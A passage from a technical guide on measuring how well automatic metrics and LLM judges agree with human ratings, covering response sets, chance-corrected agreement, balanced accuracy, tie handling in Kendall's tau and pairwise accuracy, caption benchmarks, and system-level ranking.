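The full model also includes carelessness. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish the response set a rater would consistently give when working carefully, *θ*\*, from the one the rater actually gives. A second matrix, *E*, contains the probability of each possible mistake, so the equation becomes *O* = *F* × (*E* × *θ*\*). If one in ten of the people in our example who find only "reject" reasonable clicked "accept" by mistake, the share of acceptances would rise from 30% to 34%. But it would also be 34% if nobody made a mistake and *f* were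 0.13, so we can't distinguish the two cases from forced choices alone.

If raters must choose one verdict and all resolve their doubts in the same way, they can agree completely on an item even though each of them found both verdicts reasonable. High agreement therefore does not prove that only one verdict was defensible.

A shared rule for doubtful cases, like the one TIFA's raters had, can remove the mismatch. If the judge model receives the same rule and follows it, *f* is the same for the raters and the model, and their verdicts should match. But the labels no longer show which cases were uncertain, and a user with a different rule can't reuse them.

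### Four ways to summarize the ratings

Researchers usually summarize the human ratings for each item before comparing them with the judge's. Guerdan and colleagues describe four ways to do this. The table shows each one applied to the example, with a suitable measure and its result in the last column.

| Summary | What it keeps | People | Judge | Measure and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | The most common forced choice | Reject | Accept | Matching verdicts: no match |
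| Soft | The share of forced choices for each option | Accept 30%, reject 70% | Accept 60%, reject 40% | Jensen–Shannon divergence: 0.07 |
| Hard response set | Every option that at least half include | Accept and reject | Accept and reject | Coverage: the judge's verdict is in the set |
| Soft response set | The share of response sets that include each option | Accept 60%, reject 70% | Accept 60%, reject 70% | Mean squared error: 0 |

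The hard summary is the usual single label pooled from the raters' verdicts. It suits measures that compare one verdict with another, such as the share of matching verdicts or Cohen's kappa.

The soft summary keeps the split between the raters, so the measure has to compare two sets of percentages. Jensen–Shannon divergence does this by comparing each set with the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the percentages are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Some studies use Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, but its value depends on which set comes first. In the first version of the study, reversing the order changed which judge ranked best on one dataset, so the researchers recommend Jensen–Shannon.

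Both summaries still depend on forced choices. The soft summary shows that 70% of people rejected the prediction, but not that three in seven of them would also have accepted it.

The hard response set contains every verdict that enough people found reasonable, and coverage measures whether the judge's verdict is in that set. Coverage is easy to explain, but it gives a judge full credit for either verdict whenever both are in the set. The soft response set allows a more demanding test because it records the percentage of people who included each option. These percentages can add up to more than 100 because one person may include both options. Mean squared error takes the difference between the human and the judge's share for each option, squares it, and averages the results. If people included "accept" 60% of the time and "reject" 70%, a judge that included them 90% and 20% of the time would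 have an error of (0.3² + 0.5²)/2, or 0.17. Coverage would still give this judge full credit for its usual verdict, "accept", because that verdict is in the human set.

The "at least half" in the table is also a choice. Guerdan and colleagues call this threshold τ (unrelated to Kendall's tau) and leave it to whoever uses the ratings. The caption in our example could be shown to users because 60% of people find it reasonable to accept, or withheld because 70% find it reasonable to reject. A service that describes medicine labels to blind people would probably withhold it, while a photo search engine could show it. Both can use the same human data if it is kept as response sets, but with a majority vote the decision is already made before they see the data.

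### What a "maybe" option adds

Forced choices lose information because there are only two options for three possible response sets. Many combinations of *θ* and *f* lead to the same result. For example, people would also accept 30% of the time and reject 70% if 70% of them found only "reject" reasonable and the other 30% found only "accept" reasonable.

Adding a third option, "maybe", solves this for yes-or-no ratings if raters always choose it when they find both verdicts reasonable. Each response set then has its own option, and the shares of "accept", "reject" and "maybe" are the entries of *θ*. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even without careless ratings, *θ* can be recovered from forced choices only if every possible response set has its own option.

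Listing every possible response set as a separate option works less well for longer scales. A scale with *q* points has 2^*q* − 1 possible response sets, which is 31 for the usual five points. With that many, it's easier to let raters tick all the points they consider reasonable.

The wording of the new option also matters. In the Gecko study of generated images, raters could answer a question with "I do not know the answer" or mark it as subjective, and Wiles and colleagues combined both replies into "unsure". Only marking a question as subjective suggests that several verdicts are defensible. A rater who does so because "futuristic" can mean many things may know all the facts, whereas a rater who has never seen a bottle of Irn-Bru lacks a fact that someone else could supply. In the equation, "maybe" has to mean "both verdicts are reasonable", so raters who don't know need a separate option.

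Researchers also have to decide what to do with unsure ratings. When Gecko's raters marked single words of prompts from existing collections, 13% of ratings were unsure for images by SD1.5 and 44% for images by Imagen. If the researchers had dropped these ratings, they would have compared the two systems on very different amounts of evidence.

### How much the format changes the choice of judge

Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial language models as judges on 11 real rating tasks. They ranked the judges by various measures of agreement with people, then checked how well the top-ranked judge did its intended work, such as deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how many outputs have a certain property.

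In the worst case, judges selected by the standard forced-choice method performed 31% worse than judges selected with response sets. In an example that Guerdan and colleagues present with their code, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked only fourth under forced choices. They report that such reversals were common across the tasks, and that selecting by mean squared error on response sets produced much better judges than selecting by measures based on forced choices.

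The first, smaller version of the study shows how a reversal happens. It tested five models on Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". The researchers used β (beta) for the probability that someone who picked this option would also have found "toxic" reasonable. Measured by the share of matching verdicts, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge whatever the value of β, because β has no effect on forced choices. With β at 0.3, however, Sonnet's filtering decisions matched those based on the human response sets for only 55% of comments, against 84% for Mistral Small.

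Estimates of how common toxicity is were even more sensitive. Raising β from 0 to 0.05 doubled the estimated share of toxic comments when the threshold τ was 0.5.

The weakness of this experiment is that the researchers had to assume values for β, because nobody had asked the Civil Comments raters for response sets. They checked whether 0.3 was plausible by collecting both kinds of rating from the judge models. The values were 0.32 for Sonnet and 0.44 for Mistral Small, but between 0.04 and 0.11 for the other three models. If people are more like those three, the reversal might not occur. The code for the final study has a setting for β, so some of its results probably depend on similar assumptions. The direction of the effect follows from the mathematics, but its size in a new task has to be measured.

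The 11 tasks mostly involve text, with criteria such as toxicity, factuality and relevance. The equation also applies to captions and images, but we can't assume the 31% figure holds for them. Riedler and colleagues' results suggest that a similar effect could occur with images, since people who saw the same photograph confidently chose different labels. But each person could choose only one label, so we don't know how many would have accepted a second.

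In earlier work on photographs, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) collected more than one label per person. Their paper, *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, describes how annotators could give probabilities for the most likely labels and rule out impossible ones. This is similar to a response set but doesn't mean quite the same thing. Someone who is 60% sure that a blurry animal is a cat still believes there is one right answer, whereas a person who ticks both "accept" and "reject" for a caption may have no doubt about what the photograph shows.

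### Objections to response sets

An obvious objection is cost. Collecting ratings from many people is already expensive, as *Learning from Hard Labels with Additional Supervision on Non-Hard-Labeled Classes* (2025) points out, and asking each person for probabilities is cheaper, but accurate probabilities are often hard to get. Response sets don't require probabilities. Guerdan and colleagues think response sets may save effort on yes-or-no questions, because raters don't have to deliberate over close cases, but may take longer when there are many options. They say this needs more research.

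Offering raters a "maybe" option may also reduce the number of ratings needed. In simulations for the first version of the study, judges selected using one rating per item with this option were as good as those selected using three ratings per item without it. Real raters may not use the option as consistently as simulated ones.

Raters could also tick every option to finish faster. Guerdan and colleagues reply that forcing people to choose only hides the uncertainty, which is a good answer only if raters sincerely find both verdicts defensible. If most response sets contain both verdicts, coverage gives nearly every judge a perfect score and no longer separates good judges from bad ones. Including some predictions that are clearly right or clearly wrong would help identify careless raters. A rater who ticks both options for "grated" under a photograph of diced vegetables probably isn't paying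 attention.

Moderate carelessness among raters may do less damage than expected. In the simulations, random errors in 30% of the human ratings affected the choice of judge less than forced-choice effects did. Such errors lower every judge's agreement similarly, so they often leave the ranking unchanged. However, they distort the level of agreement, and they reversed rankings in some simulated conditions.

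A more basic objection is that some criteria have one right verdict. Whether an X-ray shows a collapsed lung is a factual question, even if radiologists disagree about it, so counting both verdicts as reasonable would reward a judge for a medical error. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) describes a similar contrast in its human ratings. Raters of generated images had a clear target for comparison, but raters of invented acronyms had to say how funny they found them, and reasonable people often disagree about that. Response sets suit the acronyms better. For the X-ray, a second reading or a further scan would be more useful than letting raters tick more than one verdict.

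### When a pooled label is good enough

A majority label is safe for an item if more than half of the raters find only that verdict reasonable, because the other raters' choices then can't change the majority. With five raters, that means at least three. In the example, only 30% of raters were firmly for "accept" and 40% firmly for "reject", so the pooled label depended on the other 30%.

Detailed instructions can bring most items into this safe range. In *DV-World* (2026), a test of AI agents that make charts and dashboards, experts used a detailed guide to score work from 210 tasks. They agreed very closely (weighted kappa 0.90), and the best judge model reached 0.82 against the human ratings. If the experts' agreement had come from a shared habit in doubtful cases, a judge with a different habit would have disagreed with them much more often. A pooled label is probably adequate here.

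The label also depends on whose ratings go into it. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared judge ratings with the average rating of three experts and, separately, with that of five crowd workers. Across a series of judges, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The crowd's ratings may have been mostly noise rather than a different but defensible view, since which system had produced an item explained only about 1% of their variation. Averaging all eight people's ratings would have hidden the difference between the panels.

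A small pilot is the most direct way to check whether pooling is safe. Researchers can ask raters for both a forced choice and a response set on the same predictions, then count how often raters find both verdicts reasonable. The majority label loses little information if this is rare, but if it's common, response sets are worth collecting for the whole test.

The same pilot can help correct older data. In the example, 70% of people picked "reject", and 43% of them also found "accept" reasonable. Adding this group, which is 30% of all respondents, to the 30% who picked "accept" means that 60% of response sets include "accept". Guerdan and colleagues estimate that about 100 paired ratings are enough for a reasonable reconstruction. If 70 of those are rejections, the 43% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the percentage is similar for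 all items, which is unlikely if some questions are much vaguer than others. Without paired ratings, Guerdan and colleagues recommend keeping the full split of forced choices and comparing it with the judge's split using Jensen–Shannon divergence.

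## Computing agreement

Researchers usually express the agreement between metric scores and human ratings of the same predictions as a single number. Several formulas do this, and two of them can rank the same pair of metrics in opposite orders.

### Accept/reject verdicts

Suppose people accept 90 of 100 predictions and reject the other ten. One metric accepts everything. A more careful metric produces these counts:

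| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Metric accepts | 85 | 3 |
| Metric rejects | 5 | 7 |

Percent agreement is the share of predictions on which the metric's verdict matches the human label. It is 92% for the careful metric and 90% for the one that accepts every prediction regardless of its content.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement *A* with the agreement *E* that would result if people and metric kept their accept rates but gave their verdicts at random:

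*κ* = (*A* − *E*)/(1 − *E*)

If people accept a share *h* of the predictions and the metric accepts a share *m*, then

*E* = *h*·*m* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *m*)

The careful metric accepts 88 predictions, so *E* is 0.90 × 0.88 + 0.10 × 0.12, or 0.804, and kappa is (0.92 − 0.804)/0.196, or 0.59. For the metric that accepts everything, *E* is 0.90, the same as *A*, and kappa is 0. Kappa is 0 for any metric that gives every prediction the same verdict, as long as people accept some predictions and reject others.

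Scott's pi has the same formula except for *E*. It assumes that people and metric share one accept rate *q*, the average of *h* and *m*:

*E* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

For the careful metric, pi is also 0.59, because its accept rate is close to the human one. For the metric that accepts everything, *q* is 0.95, *E* is 0.905, and pi is −0.05. Pi is never higher than kappa on the same data, and it falls further below kappa as the two accept rates move apart.

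Both formulas are for two columns of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, even if some ratings are missing, and is based on disagreement:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement)/(expected disagreement)

In the made-up ratings for the cut vegetables, five people rated each of five answers, which gives ten pairs of raters per answer. Six pairs disagreed on "with knife", four on "into little cubes", and none on the other three answers, so the average disagreement is 20%. If we pool all 25 ratings (16 acceptances and nine rejections), 48% of all possible pairs disagree. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.20/0.48, or 0.58. With two raters and many predictions, alpha is almost the same as Scott's pi.

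On a graded scale, alpha can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters. On a five-point scale, linear weights count a one-point disagreement as a quarter of the largest possible one, and quadratic weights count it as a sixteenth.

### How the mix of predictions changes the figures

Suppose the careful metric still accepts 94.4% of acceptable predictions and rejects 70% of unacceptable ones, but the share of acceptable predictions changes.

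| Predictions that people accept | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 92% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 94% | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Percent agreement rises as kappa falls, although the metric is equally good in all three rows. The last column is the average of the two rates, 94.4% and 70%, so it doesn't depend on the mix.

When nearly all the labels are the same, kappa can be negative even if the raters usually agree. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of automatic analysis of court rulings, reports two sets of ratings of the form of summaries that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than a point, yet kappa was −0.11. Three disagreements among 14 summaries are enough to produce these figures. If two raters give every summary top marks, except that one rater marks down two summaries and the other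 marks down a different one, they agree on 11 of 14, or 78.6%, and kappa is −0.11.

Some researchers therefore replace kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), which tests judge models on deliberately lopsided data, reports percent agreement and two other measures, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For accept/reject verdicts, PABAK is 2*A* − 1. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with *E* = 2*q*(1 − *q*), which gets smaller as the labels become more lopsided. These measures are reasonable for describing how consistent a group of raters is, but risky for testing a metric. In the example with 90 acceptable predictions, the careful metric scores only slightly higher than the one that accepts everything, with a PABAK of 0.84 against 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.90 against 0.89.

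Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for the measure in the last column of the table. They start from how people use judge models, which is to compare the share of acceptable outputs, or of harmful ones, between systems. If the true shares for two systems differ by some amount, the judge will on average report that difference multiplied by

*J* = (share of acceptable predictions accepted) − (share of unacceptable predictions accepted)

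This quantity is Youden's *J*, and balanced accuracy is (*J* + 1)/2, so the two always rank judges in the same order. For the careful metric, *J* is 0.944 − 0.30, or 0.64. If one system's answers are acceptable 10 percentage points more often than another's, their scores on the metric will differ by about 6.4 points.

In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the harmless responses, while judge B caught 57% and passed 92%. B has higher percent agreement (90% against 85%) and higher kappa (0.42 against 0.38). But A has a higher *J* (0.61 against 0.49), so it would preserve more of a real difference between systems.

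A team that has to read every flagged response might still prefer B, because 41% of the responses it flagged were real violations (47 of 116), compared with 32% of A's (63 of 196). Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. The judge with the highest balanced accuracy was the best at ranking systems in 75.2% of the simulations, and the judge with the highest percent agreement was the best in 67.5%. The simulated judges had random error rates, and some were worse than guessing, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller with real judges.

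They consider chance correction irrelevant when the true labels are known. Human labels for vision-language predictions aren't quite that certain, since raters in the LAVE study made 33 errors in 400 answers. Balanced accuracy also stays the same only if the metric's error rates do, so it will fall if a new system's wrong answers are harder for the metric to spot, whatever the share of correct answers.

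The Matthews correlation coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two columns of zeros and ones, also summarizes the counts. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), which studies models that describe objects missing from aerial and satellite images, reports it alongside percent agreement and kappa. The coefficient for the careful metric is 0.59 when 90% of predictions are acceptable and 0.66 when half are, so it also depends on that proportion.

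Researchers should publish all four counts, because no single figure is enough here. Readers can then calculate any of these measures, see which kind of error is more common, and estimate how the metric would do on a different mix of labels. If there isn't room for all four, percent agreement and a chance-corrected figure are more informative together than either alone. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement, kappa and alpha because in some of its settings almost every label is "no".

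Percent agreement and kappa must also be calculated on the same items. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 judge models with human choices between two responses. On the MT-Bench test set, the judge with the highest kappa (0.51) had 84.9% agreement. They attribute the gap between the two figures to the lack of chance correction in percent agreement, but that would require chance agreement of 69%. They describe the three possible labels (A, B and tie) as balanced, which would put chance agreement near 33% and kappa at about 0.77. Most of the gap probably arises because they excluded human ties from percent agreement but apparently not from kappa. On RewardBench, where one response is always better, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, close to the 0.91 that two equally common labels would give.

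### A real case: the Modality Maturity Index

The *Modality Maturity Index* tests whether AI systems can respond with the right mixture of text, images, audio and video. To check its judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, the researchers compared 1,499 of its verdicts with human ones. The judge graded each output against a list of criteria and counted it as correct only if it met all of them. The human annotators decided whether each output was correct without seeing the criteria.

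| Output | Scott's pi | Percent agreement | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.31 | 74.4 | 281 |
| Audio | 0.45 | 73.6 | 284 |
| Text | 0.34 | 70.9 | 519 |
| Image | 0.28 | 66.5 | 415 |
| All | 0.41 | 70.8 | 1,499 |

People and the judge each accepted between 50% and 60% of all outputs, so they would have agreed by chance about half the time. The observed agreement of 70.8% is roughly two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

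Video has the highest percent agreement, but its pi is well below audio's. The formula for pi implies that chance agreement was about 63% for video and 52% for audio, so one of the two verdicts must have made up about 75% of the video verdicts but only 60% of the audio ones. The judge's 74.4% on video is little better than it would get by giving the more common verdict every time.

The overall pi of 0.41 is higher than the pi for three of the four kinds of output, and higher than the weighted average of all four, which is 0.34. This can happen when people accept most outputs of one kind and reject most of another. A judge can then get a higher overall pi by favouring the kinds that people usually accept, even if it is poor at telling a good video from a bad one. The separate figures better reflect how it handles individual outputs.

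The rule that an output must meet every criterion was not the main problem. When the researchers instead accepted outputs with an average grade of at least 0.8, agreement rose only to 73.2%. Pi peaked at 0.43 with a cutoff of 0.9. Both figures are slightly too high because the researchers chose the best cutoffs using the same data they tested them on. Developers who need a cutoff should choose it using separate predictions, and Collot and colleagues recommend the one with the highest *J*.

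In the researchers' small sample of disagreements, the main causes were incomplete criteria and edits that strayed from the original, but the judge also made clear mistakes. It counted three paragraphs in a text with two paragraphs and a title, and mistook a 30-second recording for a 20-second one. A few requests were partly a matter of taste. The judge had the original images and videos, so missing information doesn't explain why it accepted unfaithful edits. A better judge would fix the miscounts, but incomplete criteria need rewriting, and an agreement figure can't show how many disagreements come from each.

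### Correlations for graded scores

When the human ratings are scores rather than verdicts, researchers usually calculate a correlation. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points fall on a straight line when each metric score *x* is plotted against its human score *y*:

*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

Here *x̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. Pearson's coefficient uses the size of differences, but a single extreme score can change it a lot. It is also below 1 when a metric orders every prediction correctly but its scores rise along a curve instead of a straight line. Spearman's coefficient avoids both problems by applying the same formula to ranks. On the five vegetable answers, Pearson's coefficient is 0.55 and Spearman's is 0.52.

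Kendall's tau is computed from pairs of predictions. A pair is concordant if the metric and people rank the two predictions in the same order, and discordant if they rank them in opposite orders. Let *C* and *D* be the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs. With *n* predictions there are *N* = *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, and the simplest version of tau, tau-a, is (*C* − *D*)/*N*.

Pairs with equal scores are neither concordant nor discordant, so tau-a can't reach 1 if there are any. Two other versions adjust for this. In tau-b, *H* is the number of pairs with equal human scores and *M* the number with equal metric scores:

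*τ*_b = (*C* − *D*) / √((*N* − *H*)(*N* − *M*))

In tau-c, *m* is the number of different values on the human scale, or on the metric's scale if that has fewer:

*τ*_c = 2(*C* − *D*) / (*n*²(*m* − 1)/*m*)

The vegetable answers form ten pairs. Five are concordant, and one is discordant because the metric scored "with knife" higher than "into little cubes". Three pairs have equal human scores and one has equal metric scores. Tau-a is (5 − 1)/10 = 0.40, tau-b is 4/√(7 × 9) ≈ 0.50, and tau-c is 8/(25 × 2/3) = 0.48.

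Values of different correlation coefficients aren't comparable. If two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a Pearson correlation of 0.70, Spearman's coefficient will be about 0.68 but Kendall's tau only about 0.49. A metric with a tau of 0.5 in one paper may therefore be as good as one with a Spearman correlation of 0.7 in another.

### Ties

Human raters use a few whole numbers, so many predictions get the same rating. Most metrics give such finely graded scores that they almost never produce a tie. *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024), on metrics for generated images, gives the example of four images with 0, 1, 1 and 2 errors. Metric scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 have a Spearman correlation of 1. Scores of 1, 0.51, 0.49 and 0 get 0.95, although no image scores higher than one with fewer errors.

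For example, people might rate four captions 5, 5, 1 and 1. A judge model might give the same ratings, while an embedding metric gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Both score the two good captions above the two bad ones.

| Measure | Judge model | Embedding metric |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Tau-b | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Tau-c | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Pairwise accuracy, scores within 0.1 count as equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |

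Whether the judge is better depends on the measure. It does better on tau-b because it also identifies which captions are equally good. Identifying ties may matter to someone who wants to know whether a new system is an improvement, but not to someone who only wants to filter out bad captions.

A metric can also get a higher tau-b by giving captions equal scores when it can't rank them. Suppose people rate three captions 3, 2 and 1, and a metric scores the best one highest but can't separate the other two. If it orders those two at random, tau-b is 1 when the order is right and 0.33 when it's wrong, an average of 0.67. If it gives them equal scores, tau-b is 0.82, even though people rated them differently.

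Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023) showed in *Ties Matter* that the methods then used to handle ties when evaluating machine translation metrics had weaknesses, some of which developers could exploit. For example, if a metric gives every output for a source sentence the same score, the correlation for that sentence is undefined (zero divided by zero). If researchers leave such sentences out of the average, a developer can raise a metric's average correlation by making it give constant scores wherever ranking is hard.

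They proposed counting a tie as correct if people also rated the two outputs equally:

pairwise accuracy = (*C* + *T*)/*N*

where *T* is the number of pairs with equal scores from both people and metric. A second step, tie calibration, makes this fair to metrics with finely graded scores. For each metric, a program tries different thresholds, treats any two scores closer than the threshold as equal, and keeps the one that gives the highest accuracy. In the table, a threshold of 0.1 raises the embedding metric from 0.67 to 1.

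Work on generated images soon adopted the method. *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), which introduced VQAScore, uses it as the main measure on test sets with ratings from 1 to 5. *GenAI-Bench* (2024) reports it together with Pearson's and Kendall's coefficients.

Pairwise accuracy has its own version of the prevalence problem. A very large threshold turns every pair into a tie, so a calibrated metric can always score at least the share of pairs that people rated equally, without ranking anything. Dilanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, include two control metrics that give all translations of a sentence the same score. On English–German translations, these scored 0.429. BLEU scored 0.431, barely above the controls, and the best of the 26 metrics scored only 0.542. Because a metric can reach 0.43 without ranking a sentence's translations,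 reports of pairwise accuracy should always include the share of human ties.

*WeGenBench* (2026), another test of image generators, avoids this by leaving out ties. One of its measures covers only the pairs where neither the raters nor the metric gives a tie. Another is the metric's accuracy on all pairs where the metric gives a winner. These measures show whether the metric is reliable when it gives a winner, but a metric could do well by giving one only in the easiest cases, so researchers should also report how often it does so.

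### All predictions together, or one image at a time

Researchers can calculate a correlation over all predictions at once, or calculate it among the predictions for each image and average the results. Two control metrics in Dilanni and Deutsch's translation study show that this choice can greatly change the result. One used only the source sentence and the other only the reference translation, so neither used the translation it was scoring. When the researchers pooled all translations, the two metrics still had Pearson correlations with human scores of 0.26 and 0.25 and ranked 13th and 15th of 26, because they had learned which sentences are hard to translate. Among translations of the same sentence, their correlation with human scores was zero.

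A metric that used only the photograph could still agree fairly well with human ratings on data pooled across images, because captions of cluttered scenes tend to be worse. This is a reason to compare captions of the same image, at least when the metric will be used to choose between them. A single cutoff for all images still has to be tested on the pooled data.

A third control metric scored translations without using the source or the reference, so it could measure how well the text read but not whether it was correct. Tie-calibrated pairwise accuracy, calculated within each sentence, still ranked it sixth. Dilanni and Deutsch attribute this to the measure weighting every difference equally, so that many small style errors outweigh a few serious mistranslations.

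Their alternative takes into account the size of the differences between scores. For every two translations of the same sentence, they subtract one human score from the other and do the same with the metric scores. They then calculate the Pearson correlation between the human and metric differences across all sentences. Under this measure, the control metric drops to 16th. A second and third round of human ratings ranked fifth and eighth among the metrics for English–German under pairwise accuracy, but rank first and second here. As with any Pearson correlation, one extreme score can distort the result. The study covers only translation, but the calculation would also work for several captions of one photograph.

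Zhang and colleagues use a simpler measure for captions, called order accuracy. They split each caption's ratings randomly into two halves and use one half to decide which of two captions of an image people prefer. The metric gets one point for choosing the same caption and half a point for a tie. The other half of the ratings can then be scored the same way, as a human comparison for the metric. Two of the newer caption collections, Polaris and Spica, are poorly suited to this because they have only 539 and 308 usable pairs of captions, compared with 14,605 in the older Flickr8k-Expert.

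### What Kendall's tau measures on captions

Most caption studies report Kendall's tau over all captions. Zhang and colleagues show that this figure combines a metric's ability to spot the worst captions with its ability to rank the rest.

Let *L* be the set of *n_L* captions with the lowest human score and *A* the set of the *n_A* others. Any two captions in *L* have equal human scores, so pairs within *L* don't count. That leaves pairs with one caption from each set and pairs with both captions from *A*.

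For the mixed pairs, we need the AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the probability that the metric gives a randomly chosen caption from *A* a higher score than a randomly chosen one from *L*, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. There are *n_L*·*n_A* mixed pairs. A share AUC of them is concordant and the rest are discordant, so they contribute *n_L*·*n_A*·(2·AUC − 1) to *C* − *D*. The pairs within *A* contribute whatever tau-c among those captions implies. Putting both into the formula for tau-c gives

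*τ*_c = *w*₁·(2·AUC − 1) + *w*₂·*τ*_c(*A*)

*w*₁ = (2*m*/(*m* − 1)) × *n_L*·*n_A*/*n*²

*w*₂ = (*m*(*m_A* − 1)/((*m* − 1)·*m_A*)) × *n_A*²/*n*²

where *m* is the number of different human scores overall and *m_A* the number within *A*. This is an exact identity, and the weights depend only on the collection, not on the metric.

Suppose 100 captions are rated on a five-level scale and 25 of them get the lowest score. Then *m* is 5, *m_A* is 4, and the weights are 2.5 × 0.1875 = 0.47 and 0.9375 × 0.5625 = 0.53. A metric with an AUC of 0.96 and a tau of 0.30 among the other 75 captions has an overall tau of 0.47 × 0.92 + 0.53 × 0.30 = 0.59. Spotting the worst captions accounts for 73% of that. If the metric couldn't rank the other captions at all, its overall tau would still be 0.43. Raising its tau among those captions from 0.30 to 0.40 would raise the overall tau only to 0.64.

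The next table shows the split for six collections. The last three columns describe the metric with the highest tau on each collection, after Zhang and colleagues excluded metrics trained on the same captions.

| Collection | Entries with the lowest score | Highest tau | Share of tau from spotting them | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polaris | 24% | 0.605 | 70% | 0.967 |
| Nebula | 26% | 0.559 | 68% | 0.984 |
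| Spica | 26% | 0.631 | 73% | 0.974 |
| Composite | 28% | 0.663 | 61% | 0.900 |
| Flickr8k-Expert | 58% | 0.599 | 86% | 0.895 |
| Flickr8k-CF | 88% | 0.404 | 97% | 0.931 |

The taus are tau-c except for Flickr8k-CF, where researchers customarily use tau-b. Whether a tau is good depends on the data. Nearly 88% of the captions in Flickr8k-CF have the same human score, so a metric that never gives ties couldn't get a tau-b above about 0.48 there, even with a perfect ordering. A tau of 0.40 would be close to the best possible for such a metric on Flickr8k-CF, but poor on Composite.

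Most of the lowest-scoring captions describe something that isn't in the photograph, so they're easy to spot. On Polaris, 63% of captions have only one rating, which is almost always the lowest score. On Spica, more than 40% have a single rating that is the lowest score. Zhang and colleagues could pick out such single-rating captions without using the image, just by measuring how close each caption was to its nearest reference, and this simple method reached an AUC of 0.98. Excluding word-overlap metrics, every metric they ranked had an AUC of at least 0.96 on Polaris, but tau among the better captions ranged from 0.20 to 0.33. The single figure in most papers therefore doesn't show most of the difference between current metrics.

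Excluding the captions with the lowest score can also reverse the order of two metrics. On all three newer collections, Polaris, Nebula and Spica, CLIPScore agrees better with human judgement than BLEU-1, the version of BLEU that counts only single words, but BLEU-1 agrees better once those captions are excluded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the words in the references help BLEU-1 detect small differences in quality, whereas CLIPScore was built to tell whether a text belongs to an image. This fits with the finding that a version of CLIPScore that uses references makes up most or all of the difference.

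On Flickr8k-Expert, a judge model based on InternVL that is also given the references comes 17th of 33 metrics over all captions, but fourth when captions with the lowest score are excluded. It ranks reasonable captions well but is less good at identifying the worst, which make up more than half of that collection. The result without the lowest-scored captions would matter more to a developer comparing two modern captioning systems, since neither would often describe the wrong scene.

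Tau also depends on how a collection stores its ratings. Polaris has one entry per rating, so a caption that eight people rated appears eight times, sometimes with different human scores but always with the same metric score. Captions with many ratings therefore have more influence on tau, and no metric can match all the entries for a caption on which people disagreed. Nebula has one entry per caption, with the average rating. A paper should state which form and which version of tau it used.

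### Which measure suits which question

| Question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the metric give the same accept/reject verdict as people? | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa or Scott's pi | All four counts |
| How much of a real difference between systems will its verdicts preserve? | Youden's *J* or balanced accuracy | The error rate for acceptable and for unacceptable predictions |
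| How far do several raters agree with one another? | Krippendorff's alpha | Percent agreement and the share of each label |
| How close are two sets of ratings on the same scale? | Weighted kappa | The weights, and how often each rating occurs |
| Do its scores rise in step with human scores? | Pearson's coefficient | A plot, to reveal curves and extreme scores |
| Does it put predictions in the same order as people? | Spearman's coefficient or Kendall's tau | The version of tau and the share of ties |
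| Can it tell which of two predictions is better, or that they are equally good? | Pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, within each image | The result for a metric that calls every pair a tie |
| Does it reflect how much better one prediction is than another? | Pearson correlation of the differences within each image | A check for extreme scores |
| Can it spot very bad predictions? | AUC for the lowest human score | The share of predictions with that score |
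| Can it rank predictions that are at least passable? | Kendall's tau above the lowest score | The number of predictions left |

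## From single verdicts to the ranking of systems

Item-level agreement measures how well a metric matches people on individual predictions, and system-level agreement measures how well its ranking of systems matches the human ranking. The two can differ, sometimes enough to reverse a ranking.

Suppose people accept 70% of system X's answers and 65% of system Y's. The metric overrates Y relative to X, perhaps because Y's wording is closer to the references.

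| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people accept | 70% | 65% |
| Acceptable answers that the metric accepts | 85% | 95% |
| Unacceptable answers that the metric accepts | 10% | 30% |
| Metric's agreement with people | 86.5% | 86.25% |
| Metric's score for the system | 62.5% | 72.25% |

X's score is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 0.625. The metric agrees with people about equally often on both systems, yet it ranks them in the wrong order. It wrongly rejects 10.5% of X's answers and wrongly accepts 3%. For Y, it wrongly rejects 3.25% and wrongly accepts 10.5%. Agreement depends on the sum of the two errors, but a system's score depends on the difference between them:

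agreement = 1 − (wrong acceptances + wrong rejections)

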